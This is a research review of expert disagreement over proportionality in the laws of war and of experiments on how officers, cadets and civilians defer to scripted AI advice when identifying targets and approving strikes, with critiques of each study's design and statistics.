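| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

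A quarter of the officers set the limit for the headquarters at 30 deaths or fewer, and another quarter set it at 200 or more. For the small air base, a few officers gave such large numbers that the mean was almost 31,000 deaths.

These figures can be restated as the yes-or-no decision a commander usually faces about a planned strike. If the headquarters strike would kill 30 civilians, about three quarters of these officers would allow it. At 50 deaths, roughly half would, and at 200, only about a quarter. Among the academics, who considered the same case under the same law, support would fall from about three quarters at 50 deaths to about one quarter at 500.

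Expertise also did little to narrow the range of answers. For the air base, the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 100 among academics and from 12 to 100 among the public. For the headquarters, academics' answers varied much more than the public's.

Statman and colleagues checked whether subgroups agreed more closely. Nationality affected agreement, but combat experience among officers and field of study among academics made no real difference. As a practical standard of reliability, they proposed that the width of the middle half of the answers should be no larger than the median. No group met this standard for either target. For the headquarters, the ratio of width to median was 1.15 among non-American academics, who came closest, and 5.43 among American officers, who were furthest away. Americans also allowed more deaths. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* quotes Statman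 as concluding that Israeli officers tolerate far fewer civilian casualties than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the sample were American.

Training did seem to help with one part of the task. On average, academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the less valuable air base, as the principle requires, while the public's answers did not reliably differ between the two targets. This comes from comparing each person's two answers, and it is somewhat fragile for the officers because their median answer was 50 for both targets.

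The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the order of the two cases and whether the attack was in the past or the future. Before giving their own limit on civilian deaths, some participants read that the attack would kill 30 civilians. That figure affected the answers of academics and the public, and the order of the cases also affected academics. The researchers found no such effects among officers, which is encouraging, but each of the six versions of the questionnaire had only about 39 of the 234 officers, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The version with the figure also asked first whether the attack was permitted and only then for the participant's limit, so the wording may account for part of the difference. Still, seeing a figure can influence specialists in the laws of war, and a collateral damage estimate might have the same effect.

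### What the disagreement is about

One can object that the experiment asked for something no commander has to produce. In a published reply to the Hebrew report, the legal scholar Amichai Cohen argues that the treaty's drafters deliberately left "excessive" vague, and that proportionality protects civilians mainly through the care it requires. A commander has to gather information on who is nearby, plan to reduce the harm, warn people where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. Cohen adds that in the few convictions by international courts for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take all the precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive civilian harm alone.

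If Cohen is right, the experiment left out the part of the law that does most to protect civilians and measured only the rest. This is a fair criticism of the title *Unreliable Protection*. But the remaining disagreement can still do harm, because even after every precaution, some strikes will be expected to kill 50 people, and someone has to decide whether to launch them.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, another legal scholar who replied to the report, attributes the disagreement to a vague rule, conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians as a side effect, and different estimates of the military advantage. The third source matters a great deal for test design. The participants had only a short description of the headquarters, so one officer may have imagined a strike that ends the war while another imagined one that causes a day's confusion. Those two officers would disagree about the facts,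 and a fuller briefing would bring them closer. The experiment can't show how much of the spread comes from factual disagreement.

Some of the disagreement over proportionality is probably moral or political, and more briefing would not remove that part. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) ran an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics. The experts' judgements of proportionality responded to the relevant facts, as they should, but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. This link is only a correlation because ideology cannot be randomly assigned.

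*In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 follow-up by three of the original researchers, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. This seems too strong as a general claim. In their own response to Cohen and Kremnitzer, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan say that experts do converge in extreme cases, where the expected harm is either tiny or enormous compared with the military value. They suggest that the drafters may have had only the enormous cases in mind. Advice that reliably stops the worst strikes is useful, but it won't settle most of the decisions in between, which are the ones a commander is likely to call a lawyer about.

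### Judging a decision after the bodies are counted

Experts also investigate and judge strikes afterwards. Nearly 70 per cent of the academics in the proportionality experiment considered themselves qualified to join an official inquiry. IHL requires investigators to consider only the information available when the commander decided, which is difficult if they already know how many people died.

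Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result when the result was partly luck. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, examined this bias in IHL decisions with an experiment based on short written cases. The study concerned both the original decision, made under uncertainty, and the later review of whether it was proportionate and reasonable. The participants were laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. Including all three groups matters because an army might assume that lawyers or veterans are immune to the bias.

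The bias is easy to picture with the warehouse. Two investigators receive identical files on the commander's decision, down to the video and the collateral damage estimate. One learns that the building was empty, and the other that a bus arrived and 14 people died. If the second investigator is more likely to call the original approval unreasonable, the difference can only come from the outcome, because nothing else in the files differs. (The duty to suspend the attack once the bus appears is a separate question, and there the bus is relevant.)

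Instructors like to teach from real incidents, but knowing how an incident ended can distort the model answer. One example is the 2008 airstrike in Gaza on people carrying oxygen tanks that decision-makers mistook for rockets. Anyone who writes a model answer for that case now knows what the cylinders contained, and may find signs of doubt in the footage that few people would have seen at the time. A trainee who misses those signs then fails for lacking information that only the examiner had. Course designers can avoid this by having experts judge each case from material that leaves out the outcome, before they learn what it was.

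### Questions with an answer and questions with a range

Judging whether an operator applied the law correctly requires an answer key, meaning the responses that count as correct and the basis for choosing them. The experiments above suggest that this basis has to differ from one question to the next.

Some questions have a clear answer. The Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so an officer of any rank who says the opposite is wrong. It is equally wrong to say that a valuable target removes the need to consider civilians. The status of an enemy headquarters as a military objective seems nearly as clear, since 97 per cent of officers accepted it. However, as Statman and colleagues point out, experts can agree on a mistake. The text of the rule is therefore a better basis for these questions, with expert agreement as a check that the case is as simple as its author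 thinks.

Other questions have only a range of acceptable answers. If a military lawyer would accept up to 40 deaths at the headquarters and an officer says 60, nobody can show that the officer is wrong, and another lawyer might have said 150. An officer who would accept 20,000, however, is outside the range. A test can use a spread of expert answers to find the limits of the range, even if they are imprecise. A test that treated one respected expert's figure as the law and marked officers down by their distance from it would mostly measure whether they share the expert's nationality and politics.

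The harmful switch rate also works only for questions with a clear answer. If an officer's limit moves from 40 to 150 after the software recommends a strike, both figures may be reasonable, so nobody can say that a correct judgement has become a wrong one. The change is still worth recording, particularly if the officer learned nothing new about the target or the civilians between the two answers. The officer may have learned something if they can explain the change by a fact on the screen, but otherwise they probably just followed the software.

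Cohen's list of duties gives examiners a firmer basis for testing much of the rest. An examiner can check whether two officers each asked who works in the building, noticed that the estimate left out the clinic, and considered striking at night, even though the two may never agree on whether 50 deaths are excessive.

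## Experiments on identifying targets with AI advice

Questions about a target's identity usually have a right answer. For example, an aircraft is either friendly or not, and a man leaving a cabin is holding either a rifle or a camera. Researchers can therefore tell when someone changes a right answer to a wrong one. The four studies below used such tasks to test how people respond to AI advice in a military setting. Two tested officer trainees, and the other two tested only civilians. In all four, the researchers scripted the "AI" output to control when it was wrong. The tasks measured whether people got a fact right, but hardly tested the legal judgement that follows from it.

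### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. They first completed five practice rounds with no time limit, learning after each whether they were right. They then completed five easier test rounds and five harder ones. In each test round, they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

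In about eight rounds in nine, participants received advice after their first answer and could change it. In the rest, the first answer stood. The researchers randomised who gave the advice (an AI algorithm or a human analyst), how they described the adviser (as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested), and whether the advice was right. The advice was right about half the time under every description, so the algorithm described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the one described as still being tested, and neither did better than chance.

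The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn measured this background with an index that combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI and practical experience. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, novices distrust AI, people who know a little about it trust it too much, and people who know it well trust it about as much as it deserves.

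The curve doesn't fully support that last step, because it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A further analysis in the study gives the step a little more support. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. But only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so there were few real experts, and people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many other ways.

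If the curve is right, a half-day introduction to AI could make operators defer to it more than if they had taken no course. The survey cannot establish this because the researchers didn't teach anyone, but an armed force that plans to meet its training obligations with a short course should probably test whether it has this effect.

The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. It makes sense for someone who cannot do the task to defer to an algorithm described as well tested, so we can learn little from these 9,000 people about how a trained analyst who can do it would behave.

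### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to people with military training. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

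To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer. They counted an error whenever someone switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. The table gives their results, except for the last two rows, which are estimates based on their figures.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
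| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Switches as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted share of wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated harmful switch rate | about 10% | about 35% |
| Estimated share of right-advice rounds counted as "aversion" | about 89% | about 90% |

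The study reports two pairs of error rates, and the second is about twice the first because the denominators differ. The first pair, 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians, gives errors as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The second pair, 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, comes from a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, about half the total. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy and attitudes to AI, but simple division gives nearly the same rates. Cadets made 20 errors in about 258 wrong-advice rounds (7.8 per cent), and civilians made 143 in about 796 (18 per cent).

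The harmful switch rate covers only people who were right to begin with, so neither pair of figures measures it. Kahn and colleagues don't report how many first answers were right in these rounds, but practice accuracy gives a rough guide. If cadets were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, they gave about 199 correct first answers and changed 20 of them, or about 10 per cent, to wrong ones. If civilians matched their practice rate of 52 per cent, they gave about 414 and changed 143, or about 35 per cent. Civilians may have improved after the practice rounds, but even at 65 per cent accuracy their harmful switch rate would be about 28 per cent, far above the cadets'.

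### Counting agreement as aversion

The aversion rates are much less useful, because the coding seems to count participants as rejecting correct advice whenever they did not switch, even if the advice agreed with the answer they had just given. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians in this respect.

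The totals make this almost certain. The advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the study counts 229 of those, nearly nine in ten, as aversion. If all 229 were genuine rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong every time. People who had just scored 77 per cent in practice would then have been wrong almost nine times out of ten in rounds chosen because the answer was visible. It is much more likely that in most of the 229 rounds a cadet said "enemy", the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer.

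Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A more serious problem is that it counts agreement with the AI as rejection. The study therefore shows neither that aversion is more common than automation bias nor that the two groups are equally averse. It also can't give a helpful switch rate without the number of rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. The raw data should contain that number, so the researchers could probably calculate the rate quickly.

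### What the comparison with civilians can show

The cadets followed wrong advice less often, but this result is based on 20 errors. It is unclear whether their training explains the difference, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to attend West Point.

The civilians answered in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that an aircraft silhouette is as easy to read in one year as in the other, and that the average person has not learned much about AI in between. This is reasonable for reading silhouettes but less so for trust in AI. Among the civilians, the share who thought AI more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while among the cadets it was 7 points smaller. The cadets may have learned that caution at the academy, but they could also have learned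 it from three years of seeing chatbots make confident mistakes.

The difference in skill is probably a bigger problem. Practice accuracy was 77 per cent among cadets and 52 per cent among civilians, so the experiment compares a group that could do the task with one that was close to guessing. The gap between the groups remains when the statistical model includes practice accuracy, which is some reassurance, but five practice rounds measure skill crudely. The model also includes rounds in which the first answer was already wrong. This could hide the effect of skill, because better participants had more correct first answers to abandon but probably abandoned a smaller share of them.

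The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 per cent men and all attended one selective American academy, while the civilians were 43 per cent men and came from nine countries. More cadets studied science or engineering. AI background, the main subject of the 2023 study, did not predict errors in the 2026 model.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference, yet they conclude that it can reduce the risk. Supporting that conclusion would require trials that assign training at random, which researchers have run in other professions. The comparison does show that results from the general public may not predict officers' results well.

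One result does not depend on comparing the cadets with the civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), and it made no clear difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to give more weight to a tested system, but the description was no guide to accuracy here, because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. An operator who trusts a system more on evidence of testing will also trust it more when a supplier exaggerates that testing.

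### Shoot or hold fire

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian Army paper, reports an experiment closer to a soldier's task. The researchers tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon, protecting colleagues 500 metres away. The trainees watched filmed scenes of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and clicked to shoot. Their instructions were to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

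In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers varied these details and whether the screen showed a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. Each trainee saw 12 clips in random order. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the trainee shot someone holding a weapon or did not shoot someone holding a camera or phone.

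The first round had 54 participants. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected the clips had been too clear, so they darkened and blurred them and ran a second round with 27 new participants. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| Label on screen | Correct decisions, clear clips | Correct decisions, blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
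| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say these figures cover only the cabin clips. However, the figures average to the totals for all clips, 77.6 and 69.4 per cent, so they probably cover both sets.

The researchers conclude that some of the worry about vision AI is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded, but the experiment is too small to give much support to either conclusion. In the blurred round, each percentage is based on about 108 decisions, so the margin of error on the difference between two labels is roughly 12 percentage points either way. At West Point, wrong advice turned about 8 in every 100 answers from right to wrong, and an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed here. The trainees did best in the blurred round when the label was wrong, but this is more likely to be chance than a real effect.

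Half of the labels shown were also wrong, which gave the trainees little reason to rely on them. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The researchers recommend setting reliability at about 80 per cent in future experiments, which would make it harder for trainees to know when to disagree.

Trainees nearly always judged the gun-and-phone clips correctly, so a label could hardly improve their performance. The cabin clips were much harder because the camera had an unusual shape. When a person in military clothing held the camera and the label on screen was wrong, the statistical model predicts that trainees would correctly hold fire only 32 per cent of the time in the clear round and 20 per cent in the blurred one. The model's results give no sign that a correct label would have prevented many of these shootings, but the model estimates only one average effect of labels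 for each set of clips, so it can't show whether labels helped in the cases where trainees misread the object.

The paper describes trainees as hesitant to shoot, but its figures for the clear round seem to show nearly the opposite. It says trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and only 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. If about half the decisions involved a weapon, those figures would average over 82 per cent, more than the 77.6 per cent reported overall. They fit much better if they mean that 96 per cent of decisions to hold fire and 69 per cent of decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, about three shots in ten were at someone holding a camera or a phone.

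### A robot that guessed

Civilians deferred to AI most often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 American undergraduates took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Each student said which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and heard the opinion of a humanlike robot, either physically present or projected on a screen. The student then answered again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

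The robot said it could process such images but could make mistakes. It actually processed none of them, and it agreed with the student in half the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of who was right. The students never learned whether they had been correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

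Students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were correct 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. The robot disagreed in half of the trials, so the overall loss was about nine percentage points. After a disagreement, students' decisions to fire or withdraw also went against their first identification 61.9 per cent of the time. Whether the robot was in the room made no difference.

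If students' first answers were as accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed as in the rest, these figures imply that students abandoned about 53 per cent of their correct answers and corrected about 72 per cent of their wrong ones when it disagreed. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to protect them from the robot's random advice.

The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults and three virtual robots: the original humanoid, a machine with cameras that spoke in the same way, and the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. By the same estimate as before, this would mean they reversed 70 per cent of their correct answers and 62 per cent of their wrong ones. That conflicts with the researchers' own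 finding that people gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the published totals may not all cover the same trials.

Social pressure explains very little of these results. The talking robots thanked participants for changing their minds and questioned those who didn't, but when the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds almost as often with the text box (65.1 per cent of the time) as with the humanoid (67.9 per cent). Participants seem to have believed that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

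In both experiments, people who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their answer than people who had first identified enemies. This is mildly encouraging, since participants were more resistant to wrong advice that would lead to killing civilians. But it probably reflects a reluctance to kill that they already had, and they received no instruction on how to treat doubt.

The high reversal rates are partly due to the design. The researchers piloted the pictures so that people would feel neither certain nor lost, since anyone who felt certain would have no reason to listen to the robot. They also say that the task doesn't resemble military target identification. The rates of 58 and 67 per cent therefore show how far civilians can defer when they are unsure, but don't estimate how often a drone crew would defer.

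### Does deference grow as confidence falls?

People may defer to AI when they doubt what they saw, which could explain the different results. Holbrook and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they asked participants to rate their confidence before the robot spoke. In the first experiment, students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In the second experiment, the averages were 67 and 50.

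The aircraft survey gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. People who got every practice round wrong later switched after more than 25 per cent of the AI's advice, while those with perfect scores switched after 18 per cent. They had seen their results, so they presumably had some idea of how good they were. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But these rounds always came last, so tiredness or familiarity with the adviser may account for some of the difference.

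The Australian researchers tried to produce uncertainty directly by blurring the clips. Accuracy fell by eight points, as they intended, but reported confidence was higher in the blurred round than in the clear one. The trainees were also overwhelmingly confident in their wrong decisions. The experiment failed to test the explanation because the blur did not make the trainees less sure. Something other than the blur may have raised confidence, since the blurred round used a new group that included more second-year students and had more experience of similar scenarios.

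Trainees in the blurred round said the labels affected them more. With correct labels, 38 per cent reported a positive influence, compared with 29 per cent in the clear round. With incorrect labels, 45 per cent reported a negative influence, compared with 34 per cent. But their decisions did not reliably show a larger effect, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

The next table shows that skill alone does not explain the pattern across studies. It omits the Australian trainees because they saw the label while deciding, so they gave no first answer to compare.

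| Group | Accuracy before advice | Answers changed when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues: cadets | 77% (practice) | at most 28% |
| Kahn and colleagues: civilians | 52% (practice) | at most 46% |
| Holbrook and colleagues: students | 72% | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues: online adults | 65% | 67% |

The "at most" figures follow from the overall switching rates. Cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers after receiving advice and civilians 23 per cent. The adviser disagreed about half the time, so even if every change followed a disagreement, the rates could not exceed 28 and 46 per cent. (Kahn and colleagues also report lower overall rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, without explaining how the two sets relate. Using those would widen the contrast with the robot experiments.)

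Holbrook's students were far more accurate than the civilians in the aircraft task, yet they deferred to the AI more often. Their confidence may explain this, since it averaged only 55 out of 100 although they were right 72 per cent of the time. Another likely reason is that they could not check their answers, because the symbol disappeared in less than a second and the remaining picture did not show it. The Australian trainees could keep watching the person on the screen. If being able to check matters as much as it seems to, letting analysts replay the video may protect independent judgement better than a lecture on automation bias.

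People's opinion of the adviser also affects whether they follow its advice. Holbrook's participants reversed their decisions more often the more capable they thought the robot was compared with themselves, and the cadets responded to a claim of extensive testing. The evidence therefore best fits the explanation that people give way when they trust the system more than their own perception. That is a good rule if both kinds of trust are accurate, but here they often weren't. The robot was guessing, and the trainees who shot the man with the camera were mostly sure of themselves.

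These findings do not prove that low confidence causes deference, because Holbrook and colleagues measured confidence but did not randomise it. People who doubt themselves may also be more agreeable, which could explain why they defer. A better experiment would show each participant clear and degraded images in random order, record their answer and confidence before any advice appears, and check that the degraded images make people less confident.

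Training that only raises operators' confidence would probably make them resist good advice as well as bad, and the Australian trainees show that people can be confident and wrong. Operators need their confidence to match how likely they are to be right.

### A fact is not yet a legal judgement

Participants in the aircraft task only had to match shapes to a guide. They did not have to consider that a friendly aircraft is different from a civilian one, or that an enemy aircraft, such as a medical flight, may be legally protected from attack. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol. Their instructions said that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so they never had to ask whether an attack would be excessive or whether they could wait for more information.

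The Australian task did include an order about hostile intent, and the researchers meant the correct answer to reflect the rules of engagement, but they scored it by the object in the person's hand. The briefing had warned trainees that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a rifle alone did not make its owner a lawful target. A trainee who saw the rifle but held fire because they were unsure of the person's intent would have been marked wrong, even though they may have applied the order carefully. This may not have happened often, because the film clips made hostility fairly obvious, but a test of legal judgement would have to score trainees' reasons as well as their decisions.

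The participants also differed from the operators who matter most. The West Point cadets had not yet been commissioned. Of the 81 Australian trainees, ten had operated a remote weapon in training or on a mission, and four had combat experience. Experienced analysts might be better at spotting a wrong label, or they might be worse at it because they have grown used to a system that is nearly always right, which none of these participants had.

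It's also unclear whether the findings on confidence carry over to legal questions. An analyst who is unsure what a vehicle is can look again, but a commander who is unsure whether 50 deaths would be excessive has no picture to check and can't expect colleagues to agree, as the proportionality experiment with officers and academics found. That commander might rely more on a recommendation, or might treat the question as a moral one and ignore the recommendation. Experiments on approving strikes are closer to that decision than any task in which people identify a shape, a symbol or a camera.

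## Experiments and surveys on decisions to use force

A collateral damage estimate gives a commander a number, but no number can settle the legal question of whether the expected harm would be excessive. Some legal scholars predict that as AI systems supply more of these numbers, commanders will rely on them and stop considering that question. A few studies with military participants have examined AI that bears on the use of force itself. They give little reason to think that officers defer to a machine more than to a person, but much of the scholars' prediction remains untested.

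### The predicted loss of judgement

Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, uses the term "quantification logics" for the habit of turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical models. She traces it from the Vietnam War to current targeting, where AI systems can produce figures faster and for more targets. In her view, relying too heavily on such models risks displacing the contextual judgement that proportionality requires, and could make civilian harm seem normal. Her earlier policy note for the Dutch think tank HCSS, *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), warns that the software may also strengthen an illusion of precise warfare.

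Dorsey takes the phrase "choice architectures" from Taylor Woodcock, another legal scholar, to describe how the way options are presented influences a decision. Suppose the software proposes three bombs for the warehouse, with 4, 9 and 15 expected civilian deaths. A commander who picks the first may feel careful, even though the software did not list the option of waiting until the day shift had gone home.

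This argument combines two predictions that need different evidence. The first is that commanders will defer to the software, approving a strike because it recommends one. The second is that they will come to treat proportionality as only a numerical comparison, such as whether 9 expected deaths fall below a limit of 10. This could happen even to a commander who overrules the software every day. Researchers can detect deference by counting approvals and changed answers. The narrower view of proportionality would appear in the reasons people give and the questions they fail to ask, which are harder to measure.

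A third possibility is that the software makes little difference. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, which discusses the vision-AI experiments with trainee officers, points out that optimists and pessimists both assume personnel will pay attention to these tools.

### Human analysts and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross (2026) tested deference to AI among 2,015 Israeli military personnel, a far larger sample than in any of the experiments on identifying targets. They ran two experiments with a replica of the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military has used for targeting. The project's web page (University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*) describes the design as a survey experiment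 in which participants assess intelligence on a target from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and the gaps in accountability.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He also reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference, and that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, makes the more modest claim that "explainable AI" features reduce aversion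 to the system and lead to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers will automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But it does not rule out automation bias, which depends on how accurate the output is. Suppose the evidence justified 50 strikes out of 100, and participants approved 80 when the intelligence came from analysts and 65 when it came from the system. They would trust the system less than the analysts, yet still approve at least 15 unjustified strikes based on its output. Comparing approval rates is therefore not enough to detect automation bias, because researchers also have to know which outputs are wrong and count how often people accept them.

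The same problem affects the finding of algorithm aversion. Preferring a human source is a mistake only if the system is at least as reliable, and an officer who has worked with analysts for years and never with this system has some reason to prefer the analysts. A cautious lawyer would probably also advise hesitating to act on a system's output when many civilians are at risk. The hesitation is less reassuring if it disappears when a human officer presents the same case, because evidence too weak to justify a strike that will kill many civilians is too weak whoever supplies it.

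Extra detail could help an operator see that the "supply truck" has a bakery's name on its side, but it could also make a wrong output more convincing by giving plausible reasons for it. Either effect might close the gap between human and machine sources. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to attach equally detailed explanations to right and wrong outputs and see whether participants accepted only the right ones more often.

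Shereshevsky says that this is a single study with clear limitations. As in all survey experiments on the use of force, participants know that nobody will die and that researchers will read their answers, so they may be more careful about a machine than they would be late in a long shift. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to the commander's decision about the warehouse, because military personnel used a realistic interface and answered questions about approving strikes that could harm civilians.

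### Reluctance and scale

Even if commanders are more reluctant to approve a system's targets, the system may still lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths. Shereshevsky makes a related argument, based on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. As an example, he compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day.

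At that rate the system would produce 18,250 targets in a year. If commanders approved its targets only half as often as those from human analysts, they would still approve about 91 times as many. An army might not have the bombs or aircraft for so many strikes. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, without data, but it shows why a low approval rate in an experiment does not guarantee restraint in a war. Each of those strikes might also pass a proportionality assessment on its own.

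As one response, Shereshevsky and Shany consider presuming a strike unlawful if a decision-support system assisted it and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Dorsey's view that no fixed figure can determine proportionality. The two positions are compatible if the threshold is only an upper limit, so that a strike below it still needs a full assessment. In practice, people may start to treat any strike below the limit as permitted, a habit Dorsey warns about.

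### Sixty-two cadets and their advisers

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with their adviser for three months. The cadets, whose average age was 19, were on a strategic studies course. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to a humanlike robot and 21 to a human adviser. In simulated command-and-control exercises, both kinds of adviser helped with the same tasks, including gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

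After the final exercise, each cadet considered an imaginary war and chose one of five outcomes.

| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Some die | Some die | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favoured option 1, and the cadets chose a third time.

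After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer, nearly all of them towards option 5. The recommendation contained no new facts, since the options already came with their approximate death tolls. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again. Overall, 54.8 per cent of the cadets changed at this stage, so 6 of the 32 who had kept their original answer the first time must also have changed. Everyone who changed at this stage moved towards saving civilians.

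The first recommendation had almost no lasting influence. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after it, 16 ended with their original answer. The published totals imply that 13 of the other 14 ended up more protective of civilians than at the start, and one ended up less protective.

The percentages of 48 and 93 are not evidence that the second recommendation was twice as persuasive, because it went to people who had just shown that they would change their minds, and it probably matched what most of them already believed. Tossell and colleagues describe the extreme first answers as almost evenly split between the two ends of the scale, but the groups' average answers, 2.20 and 2.35, are so low that more of the cadets must have started near the civilian end. Many of them therefore had to go against their own view to follow the first recommendation and could return to it by following the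 second.

### Asking again without advice

Tossell and colleagues did not ask any group to answer again without advice, so it is unclear how many cadets would have changed their answers anyway. Some people reconsider when they get a second chance, and others take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. If 10 per cent of cadets would have changed without advice, the advice would account for about 38 of the 48 percentage points. But without advice, cadets would probably have changed their answers in both directions, whereas nearly all the changes in the study matched the advice. The advice therefore very likely had a real effect, though its size is unknown.

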